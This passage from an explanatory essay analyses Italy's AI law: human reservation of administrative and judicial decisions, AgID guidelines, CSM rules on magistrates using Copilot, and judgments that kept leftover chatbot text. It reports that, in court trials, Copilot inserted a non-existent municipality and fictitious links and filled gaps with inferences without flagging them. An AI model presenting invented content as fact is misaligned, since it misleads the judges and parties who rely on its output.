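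The lawyer Barberio (2025), in *La pubblica amministrazione, tra piani triennali e strategie*, objects to this approach as policy. He finds it paradoxical to limit AI by requiring a human contribution, because he thinks the point of the technology is to do without one. He prefers the AI Act, which requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. His objection is somewhat convincing for trivial acts, since Article 14 treats renewing a parking permit like refusing a disability benefit. It is much less convincing for refusals, where a factual error can deprive someone of money they are legally entitled to.

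### AgID's guidelines

AgID, the state digital agency, has written the most detailed instructions for offices. It adopted its final guidelines on the adoption of AI by Determination no. 169 of 9 November 2026, as Maci (2026) reports in *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA, ecco le linee guida AgID*. The official journal published a notice on 16 November, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale nella Pubblica Amministrazione adottate le nuove Linee guida AgID* (2026). AgID's draft *Linee Guida per l'adozione, l'acquisto, lo sviluppo di sistemi di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) had covered adopting, buying and developing AI together. AgID later moved buying and developing into separate drafts, which it put out for consultation in March 2026. It does not appear to have issued final versions of those by early December.

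The final guidelines require each body to have an AI strategy that fits its general plan of activities and organisation, with its digital transition officer as coordinator. According to *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA* (Meta, 2026), a trade-press article written from a supplier's point of view, the guidelines follow a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting, and draw on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA le Linee guida AgID* (2026) reports that offices must also classify risks and train all their employees.

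The same summary makes the administration responsible for decisions, whereas Article 14 makes "the person" responsible. The two are compatible if the administration answers to the citizen and the official answers to the administration. The baker wants her €10,000, not a particular employee's punishment, so the administration's responsibility matters more for her.

The two drafts are mainly about technology and contracts. AgID's *Bozza di Linee Guida per lo sviluppo di sistemi di Intelligenza Artificiale* covers architecture, data, testing, monitoring and security, and includes human centrality in one of seven principles drawn from Law 132. AgID's *Bozza di linee guida per il procurement di IA nella Pubblica Amministrazione* (2026) would apply to every component that uses AI, including one built into a larger product. A region buying grant-management software with an AI summary button would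 therefore have to treat this as an AI purchase.

The guidelines' binding force is disputed. AgID's development draft uses "DEVE" (must) for mandatory requirements and "DOVREBBE" (should) for those an office may depart from after weighing the consequences. AgID relies for its authority on Article 71 of the Digital Administration Code, under which it adopts technical and guidance rules for implementing the Code after consulting the public, the privacy authority, and the conference that brings together the state, regions and municipalities. In a 2017 opinion (no. 2122), the Council of State treated guidelines adopted this way as binding technical regulation that people can enforce in the administrative courts.

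A year before the final text, Barberio argued that AgID has no such power over AI in administrative procedures. The Code lets it set technical rules on matters such as digitalisation, computer security and data exchange between systems. Article 20 of Law 132 gives AgID the tasks of promoting AI and handling the bodies that certify it, but the law does not mention the Code. The mandate to write AI guidelines comes from a three-year government plan for public IT, which is not a law. He concluded that guidelines with a wider scope would be unlawful from the start.

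His argument is stronger against some rules than others. A requirement to keep logs or test a system before use looks like a technical rule under the Code, and an office that ignores it takes a real legal risk. A requirement about who must examine a file, or how officials must state the reasons for an act, would change administrative procedure, and AgID's legal basis for that is weak. Yet these procedural rules are the ones that would make Article 14 more precise.

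Regions and provinces are writing their own rules on AI. In May, Regione Basilicata (2026) issued 22 pages of guidelines that connect AI duties with access to documents and administrative liability. The autonomous province of Trento has drafted a regulation on AI in support of administrative work, and the privacy authority approved it on 7 October 2026, subject to data protection conditions (imgpress, *Intelligenza artificiale nella Pubblica Amministrazione. Sì condizionato alla Provincia autonoma di Trento*, 2026).

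### What offices use AI for

AgID's first survey of central administrations and operators of public services found 120 AI projects in 45 bodies, 42% of those that replied, according to ANCI Marche's slides. Efficiency was the most common aim, and many projects involved chatbots or text classification. The bodies rated 95% of their projects as not high-risk. If those ratings are right, nearly all of this work falls outside the AI Act's human oversight duties, and Italy's Article 14 is the main rule that keeps a person involved. The survey also found limited attention to data quality, which is worrying for officials who rely on the output. Manganaro cites an estimate of 400 public-sector AI projects by the end of 2026.

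The regional council of Calabria tested AI on a harder task. Italian law lets anyone request documents from a public body, and if the request fails, they can ask the body's transparency officer to re-examine it. The officer must weigh the public interest in disclosure against harms such as loss of privacy. In the test, a chatbot working from internal documents in a controlled environment (the slides mention Google's NotebookLM) identified which access regime applied, weighed the two sides, and favoured protecting sensitive data.

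Before the chatbot gave its final answer, a member of staff noticed that it lacked financial reports the council had already published, added them, and had it refine its response. This is a better check than a signature because the person contributed knowledge that the system did not have. But in such a case, weighing disclosure against harm is the decision, so the chatbot did much more than gather material. The use complies with Article 14 only if the transparency officer repeats the weighing and is ready to reach a different result.

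ANCI Marche takes the test as proof that an explainable system can reconstruct the legal reasoning behind its answer. That seems too generous, because a chatbot can give persuasive reasons that do not match how it produced the answer. An officer who finds those reasons convincing may be less inclined to open the documents.

### Challenging the act

The baker has 60 days to challenge her refusal in the regional administrative court. Her best argument, which does not depend on AI, is that the invoice dates from February, so the refusal rests on a false fact. She can also argue that the office ignored her reply and made no adequate inquiry. Administrative courts annulled acts on such grounds long before Law 132.

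The use of AI matters more when the refusal may have been correct. Suppose a florist did buy a refrigerator in November, and the officer confirmed the refusal without looking at the application. Under Article 21-octies of Law 241, a court does not annul an act for breach of rules on procedure or form if the act was bound, meaning that the law left the official no discretion, and its content evidently could not have been different. If Article 14(2) is a rule of procedure, the florist loses, although no human examined the application. A butcher is in a stronger position if the program classed an estimated saving of 14% as insignificant. An official could have judged the saving differently, so this exception does not protect the refusal from annulment.

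Article 21-octies thus removes much of the reservation's force for bound decisions, provided that the machine's result was correct. A florist challenging a refusal could argue that the exception does not apply because Article 14(2) determines who holds the power to decide, which is more than a procedural matter. That argument is reasonable but untested. Even if it succeeded, the office could examine the file properly and issue the same refusal again.

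An office that lets a program write vague, interchangeable reasons for its decisions may lose in court because the reasons are inadequate, even if nobody proves that a program wrote them. In 2014 the Council of State (no. 1629) held that missing reasons are not just a defect of form that Article 21-octies can excuse. Other rulings have been more lenient with bound acts, where the office has no discretion.

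ANCI Marche's slides describe an act that lacks the human contribution as annullable. Unlike a void act, an annullable one takes effect and becomes final if nobody challenges it in time. People who do not know that a program decided their case are unlikely to challenge it on that ground, which makes the duty of traceability more important.

In a case before the Marche regional court (no. 758 of 2026), which the slides also summarise, a company excluded from a public tender argued that the report behind its exclusion was so illogical and generic that someone must have produced it with undeclared AI. The company relied on Article 30 of the public contracts code. The authority won, partly because the company had not proved that AI was used. The result is understandable, since people also write illogical and generic reports. But the authority, not the company, knew how the report was produced.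 A court applying Article 14(1) could reasonably ask the authority to disclose its records, and hold it against the authority if there were none.

The Lazio regional court was firmer in judgment no. 1895 of 2026, holding that automated procedures cannot bypass the rule reserving decisions to humans. In the passage that ANCI Marche quotes, the court bases this on the Constitution, Law 241 and the Digital Administration Code, and does not cite Article 14. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a judgment annulling an act for breach of Article 14. This may be partly because the older rules already give claimants most of what they need.

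### The official's own money

The Court of Auditors (Corte dei conti) can also order repayment from an official who causes a loss to public funds. The court's own prosecutor, not the citizen, brings the case and must show intent or gross negligence. Article 14 calls the official "solely responsible", but this does not lower that threshold.

A January 2026 reform (Law no. 1) defined gross negligence to include a manifest breach of the law, asserting a fact that the file incontestably excludes, and denying one that the file incontestably establishes. This definition closely fits some AI errors. An officer who confirms "late purchase" when the invoice in the file shows February has asserted something that the file excludes. An officer who relies on a wrong energy estimate that nothing in the file contradicts is much safer. The law therefore gives officials a reason to open the documents but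 little reason to question a score they cannot check.

The reform also caps what the official pays at 30% of the loss, and at most twice a year's gross pay, except in cases of intent or unlawful enrichment. If the region wrongly pays a shop €10,000, the official risks up to €3,000. If it wrongly refuses the baker, the region loses nothing unless she sues and it has to compensate her. An official worried about personal liability will therefore check the program's approvals more carefully than its refusals, although it is the refusals that harm applicants.

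## What judges may and may not do with AI

Article 15 reserves both the ruling and the reasoning behind it to the magistrate. It also puts the Ministry of Justice in charge of the AI tools. Most of the practical detail comes from the Consiglio superiore della magistratura (CSM), the self-governing council of Italy's ordinary judges and prosecutors. In July 2026 the CSM allowed magistrates to put case files into a commercial AI assistant.

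### The four paragraphs of Article 15

Paragraph 1 contains the reservation. As printed in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, it applies to any use of AI in judicial activity and has no end date. The other three paragraphs deal with organisation.

Under paragraph 2, the Ministry regulates the use of AI for organising justice services, simplifying judicial work and handling ancillary administrative tasks. A program that sets hearing dates clearly falls within this paragraph, but the scope of "simplifying judicial work" is less clear. A summary of the pleadings simplifies a judge's work, but it also affects what the judge notices in them. The same tool can therefore fall under the Ministry's power and influence the decisions that paragraph 1 reserves to judges.

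Paragraph 3 is transitional. Until the AI Act is fully in operation, the Ministry authorises experiments with AI and its regular use in the "ordinary judicial offices", meaning the civil and criminal courts and the prosecutors' offices. It must first consult the two national AI authorities, AgID and the cybersecurity agency ACN, but it need not consult the CSM. In October 2025 the CSM expected this phase to end in August 2026. Because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, the Ministry's temporary power will probably last at least sixteen months longer.

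Paragraph 4 makes the Minister responsible for promoting AI courses for magistrates and for training court staff. A 2023 UNESCO survey of justice professionals in 96 countries, cited by Iannone in *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato*, found that 44% already used AI at work but only 9% had received training or guidance from their institution. Riva Crugnola (2026), in *La formazione tecnologica dei magistrati*, argues that training has to be built into the design of court technology, which would require the Ministry's designers and the magistrates' trainers to work together.

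### Judges subject only to the law

Article 101 of the Constitution makes judges subject only to the law, so no minister may tell a judge how to decide or which interpretation to prefer. Article 110 makes the Minister of Justice responsible for organising and running justice services. Buildings and photocopiers clearly fall under the minister's responsibility, but an AI research tool is harder to classify because it is office equipment whose output includes suggested interpretations of the law.

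The magistrate De Robbio (2026), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice*, explains how the Ministry's control over the tool could become control over the ruling. Someone could configure a case-law database to discard precedents that depart from the dominant line of the Court of Cassation or, in a worse future, from the government's line. A judge who searched it would find only decisions that agree with one another, follow them, and believe the conclusion was independent. Neither the judge nor the lawyers who might appeal could see the selection criteria. De Robbio concludes that configuring such a system cannot be a ministerial "service" like any other, and that magistrates must take part in it.

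His example is hypothetical, and judges can still look elsewhere for precedents. But this kind of influence does not require bad intentions. Somebody has to choose the default setting, and a supplier's default that puts recent Cassation rulings first would have a similar effect.

The constitutional scholars Dal Canto and Rovelli see a wider problem, which they call the ministerial "monopolisation" of the digitisation of justice. The CSM approved its opinion on the bill on 25 September 2025, eight days after Parliament's final vote. It then asked for a joint "sandbox", a controlled environment where it and the Ministry would test judicial AI. Article 20 of the law puts AgID and ACN in charge of sandboxes and requires them to consult the Ministry of Justice on systems for the courts, but again leaves out the CSM.

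In its 2026 update, the CSM conceded more than it had to. It accepted that only the Ministry may identify and authorise AI systems for judicial offices, and cited paragraph 2 of Article 15 as the basis. The power to authorise is in paragraph 3, which is temporary. If paragraph 2 were the right basis, the Ministry would keep an exclusive power over judges' AI tools after the transitional period. The citation may be a mistake, but the Ministry could rely on it later.

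### The recommendations of October 2025

The CSM adopted its first rules on 8 October 2025, two days before the law took effect. Its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025) exclude unauthorised AI from judicial activity in the strict sense. Magistrates may use only tools that the Ministry supplies within its own network, and a person must review the output. The CSM did not want a total ban, because it feared that magistrates would be unprepared and dependent on outside suppliers when the European rules arrived. It allowed supervised experiments on anonymised case material, such as those in the courts of Bologna, Catania and Milan.

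The text gives a non-exhaustive list of twelve permitted uses. Most are office work: statistics, hearing calendars, slides, tables, translation, proofreading, searches of legal scholarship and summaries of rulings that the court may disclose. Two are closer to judging. AI may check accounts and certificates in a case file, with the data anonymised where appropriate, and may produce standard drafts for simple, repetitive matters, which the magistrate or an assistant then adapts to the case. The CSM based the list on an exception in the AI Act for tools that do not materially influence a decision, and admitted that this exception leaves a "grey area" between judicial and organisational work.

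The CSM treats searches for precedents separately. AI may help to build a query and sort the results by subject. A system that automatically picks the "most relevant" rulings, suggests the prevailing interpretation or generates outlines of reasons from recurring patterns falls outside the exception, because it can affect the judge's evaluation. The CSM also wants either databases to be complete and up to date or magistrates to supervise how rulings are selected and classified. De Robbio made largely the same point about ranking four months later.

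Magistrates were not to enter sensitive or confidential data, or material covered by investigative secrecy, into AI systems, even indirectly, because a system might re-identify people by combining data sets. The CSM did not consider a commercial supplier's contractual promise of confidentiality satisfactory. It preferred models on servers controlled by the Ministry, or open models running on magistrates' own computers.

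The text's requirements for checking AI output go well beyond Article 15. Users must supervise every use, correct unreliable results, and always ensure they can reach the AI's conclusions independently. Read literally, this last duty cancels much of the time saved. The CSM seems to have accepted this, because it wants AI mainly to free time for deciding, not just to increase output. It reasons that individual judges will never be able to inspect the algorithms, so they need time to test the results and, if unconvinced, to explain why they depart from them.

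The CSM's recommendations do not have the force of law. Ignoring them is not in itself a disciplinary offence, because Legislative Decree 109 of 2006 defines those offences exhaustively. In *La responsabilità disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all'intelligenza artificiale*, Sanlorenzo (2026) stresses that breaking an ethical rule is a disciplinary offence only if a statute makes it one, and sees the CSM's text as guidance and a call for caution.

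### Case files and Copilot, July 2026

On 1 January 2026 the Ministry began testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant built into office software, in judicial offices. The CSM's *Aggiornamento delle raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2026), which the council approved on 22 July, allows magistrates to use it on real cases, subject to conditions. L'Indipendente's *La magistratura normalizza l'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) describes the change as a move from an exploratory phase to an operational one.

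The CSM relied on the Ministry's assurances, given in February, that Copilot's data stay in Italy, that the Ministry's installation is separate from those of other customers, and that Microsoft does not train its models on what magistrates type or upload. The Ministry also said it can label documents so that Copilot cannot process them. These assurances answer one of De Robbio's fears, that anything a judge enters will remain in the system for ever and shape other people's results. In relying on them, the CSM changed its position, because nine months earlier it had wanted something stronger than a supplier's guarantees.

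Magistrates may now use Copilot on case files, as an experiment, for work that belongs to the "analytical and reconstructive" phase and does not affect legal, interpretative or decisional evaluations. Five conditions apply together:

- Personal data may enter only the Ministry's own installation. Anonymising the documents first is recommended but not compulsory.
- Consumer versions of Copilot and all other unauthorised generative systems are forbidden.
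- The magistrate must check every output before using it. In structured workflows such as the one tried in Catania, the process must stop until a person expressly approves each stage.
- Where possible, prompts should follow a fixed structure that confines the system to the documents in the file.
- The magistrate must have had adequate technical training.

The update adds five uses to those it carries over from October: classifying documents by type and function, analysing the parties' pleadings to reconstruct their positions, summarising case documents for filing, comparing the parties' positions to identify what is in dispute and what needs proof, and filling in standard forms such as European arrest warrants. It excludes entrusting AI with drafting rulings or using it to formulate the operative part, which states who wins and what they get.

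The same document describes problems with Copilot that the CSM's technical unit had reported in April, from the more advanced trials at the Catania civil court and the office of the prosecutor general in Perugia. In one task, Copilot was told to catalogue lists of real estate using only the scanned documents provided. It inserted a municipality that does not exist, without marking it as uncertain. It also produced fictitious links and tended to fill gaps with inferences instead of reporting the gaps. The CSM concluded that standard Copilot is not an adequate long-term solution for the courts, and complained that lawyers often have better, specialised tools.

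Iannone, a judge at the Naples Court of Appeal, defends the apparent contradiction of extending a product's use while documenting its structural faults. She sees it as a way to confine the available tool to limited, verifiable and reversible uses while learning what a better one needs. Her defence is fair, particularly if magistrates would realistically use a chatbot on a private phone instead. But it leaves individual magistrates to catch the errors in the meantime, and Iannone herself says they cannot be expected to compensate, case by case, for design defects.

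### One civil file

An invented case shows the difference between reconstructing a file and evaluating it. Carla sues a builder over a leaking roof. She noticed a damp patch on 2 November. On 10 January an engineer told her that the builder had laid the roof badly, and on 20 January she reported the defect to the builder in writing. Under the Civil Code, a client must report defects within 60 days of discovering them. If Carla discovered the defect in November, she reported it after 79 days and loses. If she discovered it in January, she reported it after ten days and the claim can go ahead. The deadline does not apply if the builder acknowledged the defect, and a neighbour says he heard the builder do so.

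Copilot may compile a chronology by extracting the dates and listing each event with the document and page it comes from. Neither CSM text mentions chronologies by name, but Iannone includes dates among the things AI may extract, and the work is plainly reconstructive. The entry for 2 November must read "damp patch noticed", not "defect discovered". Although the table looks like clerical work, the second wording would settle the main legal question in the case.

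Two of the new uses allow Copilot to set out and compare each side's arguments. This can come close to legal evaluation, which the judge must do. In Italian civil procedure, a judge may treat a fact as established if the other side does not specifically contest it. If Copilot writes that a builder "does not dispute" a neighbour's account, the judge might stop looking for evidence of it. Whether a vague denial in the builder's filing counts as contesting the account is a legal evaluation, so the judge has to read the denial itself.

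Copilot may help a judge search for precedents, such as rulings on when a client "discovers" a defect, and may sort them by subject, but it may not tell the judge which line of cases prevails. *IA e machina sapiens della giustizia*, a practical guide to using Copilot in court work, calls this "mapping without selecting". This is difficult in practice, because any list of forty rulings gives some more prominence than others. The judge also has to open each ruling, because Copilot's links have been unreliable.

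A judge may use Copilot to find every passage in which the neighbour, a witness, describes the conversation, to place each one beside the builder's version, and to check whether the neighbour gave different dates, as he did here. The judge may not use it to decide whether the two dates make him unreliable, because that decision is reserved to the judge. Iannone also holds that AI may not judge credibility, decide that a piece of evidence is decisive, or fill gaps in the file.

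The CSM does not allow Copilot to draft the reasons in a contested case like Carla's, but the judge may write them and then ask Copilot to improve the style. The rules are less clear if the judge decides for Carla, types five lines of reasons, and asks Copilot to expand them to four pages. Article 15 would probably permit this, since a human made every reserved decision. The July update seems to rule it out, because it excludes any use that amounts to "preparing" judicial rulings. Yet Iannone, a judge at a court of appeal, reads the October recommendations as accepting AI support in writing draft judgments, and other judges will probably read them the same way. Those recommendations do allow standard drafts in simple, repetitive matters.

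The CSM therefore lets Carla's judge use AI for the first three steps with restrictions, for a small part of the fourth, and only for polishing in the fifth. Iannone accepts that reconstruction is not neutral, because the order of documents and the choice of categories affect which information stands out. She would still permit it but require fixed categories, precise references, clearly marked gaps and the option of viewing alternative versions, though Copilot does little of this by itself.

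### Influence before the decision

Critics object that reserving the final decision to humans protects the last step of a process whose earlier steps matter more. De Robbio illustrates this with mafia trials. Italian courts do not convict someone of belonging to a mafia association on the word of one cooperating witness alone, but a second such witness can provide the necessary corroboration. A judge could ask an AI system to search the file, list the defendants whom two witnesses accuse, and write the convictions, or could ask only for the list and write the convictions personally. In both cases, De Robbio argues, the decision is human and lawful only if the judge adds reasoning that a reader can follow in the judgment. Checking whether the second witness simply repeated the first matters much more than who writes the operative part.

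He then undermines his own test by pointing out that the software the Ministry supplies can also write the paragraphs of reasoning that are supposed to prove a human thought about the case. Lazy judges have always copied passages from earlier judgments, but he argues that they at least had to read what they copied, whereas now they can obtain a complete judgment without reading it or opening the file. He slightly overstates how much reading copying and pasting required. But he is right that plausible reasons now take far less effort to produce, and are therefore much weaker evidence that a judge has thought about the case.

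De Robbio sees similar dangers in sentencing, where a judge might convict independently and then let software suggest the penalty from past cases. Italian criminal procedure already forbids expert reports on a defendant's character or tendency to offend, except on questions of mental illness. He takes this as a sign that only the judge, and no other person or machine, may make such assessments. This is one of his better arguments because it rests on an existing rule rather than a prediction about technology.

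He also connects AI with the pressure to clear cases. Italy's EU-funded recovery plan required large cuts in the backlog by June 2026. A decree-law of August 2025 offered judges money and career advantages for disposing of other courts' old cases, and sent trainee magistrates to help the courts of appeal clear their backlog. In the same months, the Ministry was giving magistrates an AI tool ideal for working faster. The deadline has passed, but the backlogs and productivity targets remain. The CSM only recommends protecting time for deciding, and a judge with too many files may find this the easiest of its recommendations to ignore.

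Longo (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale generativa e giustizia*, asks what guarantees that human supervision will not gradually become a formality as the technology improves. Improvement makes the problem worse, because users stay alert when a tool invents a municipality every week but not when it does so every two years. Longo recalls a Colombian case in which a judge put four legal questions to ChatGPT and copied the answers into a ruling on health benefits. In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court held that judges may use AI as long as it does not replace human judgement, and added a long list of conditions, starting with transparency. Article 15 adopts the court's main principle but not its transparency condition.

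### What reasons and appeals can catch

The reply to critics is that the Italian Constitution requires judges to give reasons for every ruling, and the losing party can usually appeal. If a judge has adopted a machine's error, it should appear in those reasons, where the losing party has a strong interest in finding it.

This answer is fairly strong in a case like Carla's. Her lawyer knows what she pleaded and will notice at once if the judge ignored the builder's acknowledgement because the summary left it out. An invented precedent is also easy to expose. In June 2026 the Court of Cassation imposed an increased fine over a criminal appeal that cited non-existent rulings, and said that ordinary professional diligence would have revealed the problem. That case concerned a lawyer's document, but Iannone argues that the same standard of checking should apply to everyone in the judicial system.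 Chatbot text has also appeared in judgments from Palermo and Oristano.

Written reasons and appeals are much weaker safeguards when AI affects a choice that could reasonably have gone either way. Suppose the judge found the neighbour unconvincing partly because Copilot's summary began with the two different dates he gave. The judge will write that the neighbour contradicted himself, which is true, and a court of appeal has no reason to suspect that a summary in a different order would have led to a different result. The Court of Cassation, which reviews law and not facts, is even less likely to intervene. Appeals also cost money, so people with small claims often cannot afford to find out whether the judge read the file. Appeal judges may also use the same ministry tool, with the same default ranking of precedents.

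A record of how the judge used AI would help. Iannone proposes that, for significant uses, courts keep the system version, the documents it processed, the relevant prompts, outputs and checks. She would also require approval at each checkpoint to involve real work, such as comparing an entry with its source, rather than just a click to continue. But such logs would show how each judge thinks and how fast each judge works. The CSM has firmly opposed any profiling of individual magistrates, and a file of their prompts in the Ministry's installation could easily be used for that. Iannone would therefore fix in advance who may read the logs, for what purpose and for how long. Until someone adopts such rules, a party who suspects that Copilot shaped a judgment has little evidence beyond the judgment itself.

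### Prosecutors, police and the other judges

Galgani questions whether Law 132 can govern AI in the justice system, especially in criminal proceedings. Much of what decides a criminal case happens before a judge sees it, and Article 15(1) covers prosecutors but not police officers. If police software reduces a thousand faces to three suspects, the prosecutor still decides whom to charge, but only from the three people the software selected. Article 14 does not obviously cover this use either, because a police report to a prosecutor is not an administrative act. Police use of AI in investigations therefore seems to fall under neither reservation, and at most under the general principles of Article 3.

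Article 24 left police use of AI to government decrees. De Robbio finds this worrying when combined with the Ministry's control over judges' tools, because the executive would write the rules for both the investigation and the trial.

It is unclear whether prosecutors may upload secret investigation files to AI tools. In October 2025 the CSM prohibited entering material covered by investigative secrecy. The July update allows case files containing personal data, does not mention that secrecy, and keeps in force whatever it does not expressly change. On a cautious reading, prosecutors may not upload secret files, even to the Ministry's Copilot. The distinction between reconstruction and evaluation is also harder to apply to prosecutors than to civil judges, because putting the facts in order during an investigation is a large part of deciding whom to pursue.

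The Ministry of Justice's power of authorisation under paragraph 3 covers only "ordinary judicial offices", which do not include tax courts. Paragraph 1 has no such limit, and the tax judges' governing body, the Consiglio di Presidenza della Giustizia Tributaria, takes this view in its *Delibera n. 275/2026* (2026). The resolution applies Article 15 to tax judges and excludes "predictive justice", meaning systems that forecast the outcome of a case from earlier ones. The governing body plans experiments with the Ministry of Economy and Finance, which also oversees the tax agency, the taxpayer's usual opponent in these courts. Who configures the judge's tools therefore matters more here than under the Ministry of Justice.

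The tax council is more permissive than the CSM in some respects. It would let AI check experts' reports for anomalies, group similar appeals together and point judges to the latest or most settled case law, which is close to what the CSM regards as risky. It even lists drafting among the uses it would test in a secure environment. In return, it asks judges who use AI to give fuller reasons. This is a sensible safeguard, although judges could also use AI to lengthen their reasons without giving the case any more thought. The resolution is less reliable as a guide to the law. It attributes a rule on AI in the courts to Article 10, which is about health care. It also suggests at one point that an act is invalid if human supervision was merely formal, but Law 132 contains no such provision.

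Administrative courts and the Court of Auditors are in a similar position to the tax courts. The reservation in paragraph 1 covers their judges, but the Ministry of Justice does not authorise their tools.

Honorary judges, such as the justices of the peace who hear smaller civil claims and challenges to traffic fines, are not career magistrates. But the Constitution calls them honorary magistrates, and they work in ordinary judicial offices, so paragraphs 1 and 3 should both apply to them. Their access to the tools is less certain. In October 2025 the CSM asked the Ministry for a purpose-built AI system for all "ordinary magistrates", a term that normally means career judges and prosecutors. Justices of the peace handle many short, similar cases, for which a ready-made draft is most tempting. Under the July update, they would need adequate training before putting any case file into Copilot.

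## Court judgments that contained a chatbot's words

In autumn 2026, Italian newspapers reported on two judgments, from the tax court in Palermo and the civil court in Oristano, Sardinia, that still contained part of a chatbot's reply. Article 15 reserves the ruling and its reasoning to the magistrate. These cases are the closest it has come to a practical test, because judges who use AI normally leave no sign of it in the text.

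### The message on page three

The Palermo case concerned an appeal of 30 June 2025. The third page of the judgment contains a first-person message about having removed duplications, trimmed redundant parts, merged repetitive passages on "the precautionary nature and on proportionality", smoothed the logical links and "fixed the final part". The news site Open published these words on 30 September, and Zazoom's *Ho sistemato la parte finale la svista del giudice nella sentenza* (2026) reprints them. The message began with "Perfetto" and appeared between the judgment's account of the facts and its reasons, according to an excerpt from the newspaper Domani in Libero 24x7's *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano di un giudice che scrive*.

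A chatbot can only remove duplications from an existing text, so someone had probably pasted in a draft and asked for a tidier version. If the judge wrote that draft, the chatbot was copy-editing, a task for which the CSM allows ordinary judges to use an authorised tool. But the message would look the same if the chatbot had also written the draft.

Editing can also change a judgment. The words "precautionary" and "proportionality" suggest a dispute over a measure that secures a tax debt, such as a block on the taxpayer's car. Suppose the draft called the block proportionate in one passage because the debt was large, and in another because the taxpayer had ignored two reminders. A chatbot that merged the passages might keep only the first reason, and the taxpayer would then appeal against half of the judge's reasoning. Editing "the final part" is more worrying, because an Italian judgment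 ends with the operative part. The chatbot may have changed only a comma there, or it may have changed an amount.

None of this breaches Article 15 if the judge compared the new version with the old one. The message is good but not conclusive evidence that the judge did not, since anyone who read page three attentively would have deleted it. People skip the opening lines of a chatbot's reply, and an assistant may have pasted the text in after the judge approved it. Italian courts can correct clerical errors in their own judgments, so a short order could remove the message without changing the reasoning.

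Tp24's *Palermo, il giudice usa l’intelligenza artificiale per la sentenza* (2026) joked that copying everything is a fairly simple way to get caught. A judge who leaves a chatbot's stray line in a judgment can become a national story even if the chatbot only helped with punctuation, while deleting that line can hide the delegation of a whole case. The known cases therefore show which judges were careless with the final text, but very little about how many let AI decide.

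The Palermo story led the court and the public prosecutor's office in Catania, also in Sicily, to set ground rules within a week. Distefano (2026), in *Ia nella giustizia*, sums these up as allowing the use of AI, but with rigorous checks.

### Oristano and the Cagliari appeal

Domani called the Palermo case the first in Italy of a judge writing a judgment with AI. The Oristano judgment is probably older, although newspapers reported it later. The Cagliari Court of Appeal had already ruled on it in the summer of 2026, according to an excerpt from the newspaper La Verità in Zazoom's *Giudice usa l’Intelligenza artificiale il collega lo grazia* (2026).

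L'Italiano's *«Perfetto, ti scrivo la sentenza». Il giudice usa ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the phrase "Ti preparo il paragrafo" ("I'll prepare the paragraph for you") was left in the Oristano judgment. This is more awkward for the judge than the Palermo message, because the chatbot is offering to write new text rather than revise existing text. But the phrase refers to a paragraph, while L'Italiano's headline has the chatbot offering to write the judgment, which would be much more serious. L'Unione Sarda's *L’AI indossa la toga* (2026) says more cautiously that the judge wrote the judgment partly with AI.

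The appellant seems to have argued that the judge had handed the decision to the chatbot. The Court of Appeal held that the phrase did not prove this, and upheld the judgment. La Verità overstated the ruling when it wrote that the court had "acquitted" the judge and officially cleared AI as a support for the courts. A civil appeal court rules on the judgment and cannot acquit or punish the person who wrote it. The court found only that delegation had not been proved. This does not make delegation permissible, and if anything the court's reasoning implies that proof would have mattered.

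Civil appeals in Italy often take more than a year, so the Oristano judge may have written the judgment before Article 15 took effect on 10 October 2025. If so, the case is an indirect test of the article, but still a useful one, because the Constitution already entrusted judging to magistrates and the question of proof would have been the same.

The Cagliari court was probably right on that question. The phrase shows that somebody pasted a chatbot's text into a judgment, but not who had decided the point that the text explains.

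### What the appellant would have to prove

An invented example shows how little a finished paragraph reveals. Carla brings a claim over her leaking roof. She wins if she discovered the defect in January, from the engineer, and loses if she discovered it in November. The judgment contains a clear paragraph in favour of January, with a chatbot's words above it, "I'll prepare the paragraph for you".

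The judge may have told the chatbot that Carla discovered the defect on 10 January, because she learned its cause only from the engineer's report, and asked for this to be put into formal prose. Or the judge may have typed the two dates and asked for a paragraph on whether the claim was in time, or uploaded both sides' pleadings and asked for a judgment, one paragraph at a time. Article 15 probably allows the first request, since the judge had already settled the point. It forbids the other two unless the judge then worked through the question independently. But all three requests could produce an identical paragraph and the same leftover phrase.

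An appellant who claims that the machine decided must therefore prove that the judge used AI, had not already reached a view when making the request, and did not examine the answer properly afterwards. A chatbot's phrase left in the judgment proves that the judge used AI. It supports, but does not prove, the claim that the judge failed to check the answer. It is almost no evidence of whether the judge had already reached a view, which is the most important question.

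Only the prompt would help much there, and the appellant has no practical way to obtain it, since the judge has no duty to keep or disclose it. If the judge used a private account, the judge and the supplier have the conversation, and the judge can delete it. Civil courts can order a party or a third party to produce a specific document, but using that power to obtain another judge's chat history would be new. It would also face the objection that how a judge reaches a decision is private.

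Even a complete log would not settle every case. It would clear a judge who had dictated the answer to the chatbot. But a judge who had asked an open question could reply that they then spent an hour studying the engineer's report, which the log would not record. Proving the accusation would therefore also require other evidence.

There is sometimes evidence that a judge did not decide a case. Italian civil courts may infer an unknown fact from clues that are serious, precise and consistent with one another. A stray chatbot phrase is one clue, but the inference would be much stronger if the judgment also contained an invented precedent, a witness who never testified and a date that appears nowhere in the file. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Oristano appellant had more than the phrase.

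In the teachers' cases, the administrative courts put the burden of explanation on the ministry, but a judge who signs a chatbot's paragraph owes no similar explanation. The difference is partly justified, because a judgment already contains reasons that the loser can attack, whereas the teachers had only a list of postings. That justification is less convincing when the doubt is about where the reasons came from.

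### Which defect could the Oristano judgment have?

Proving that the judge used AI is only part of the appellant's difficulty. A civil judgment is not void just because the judge broke a rule in preparing it. Under the Code of Civil Procedure, a court may declare an act void for a formal defect only if the law provides for this or the act lacks something indispensable to its purpose. Law 132 does not provide for voidness, so the appellant has to fit the use of AI into a defect that the law already recognises.

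A judgment without reasons is void, so missing reasons are the simplest ground for challenging a judgment that contains a chatbot's words. That ground does not help in the Oristano case, because the chatbot supplied part of the reasoning.

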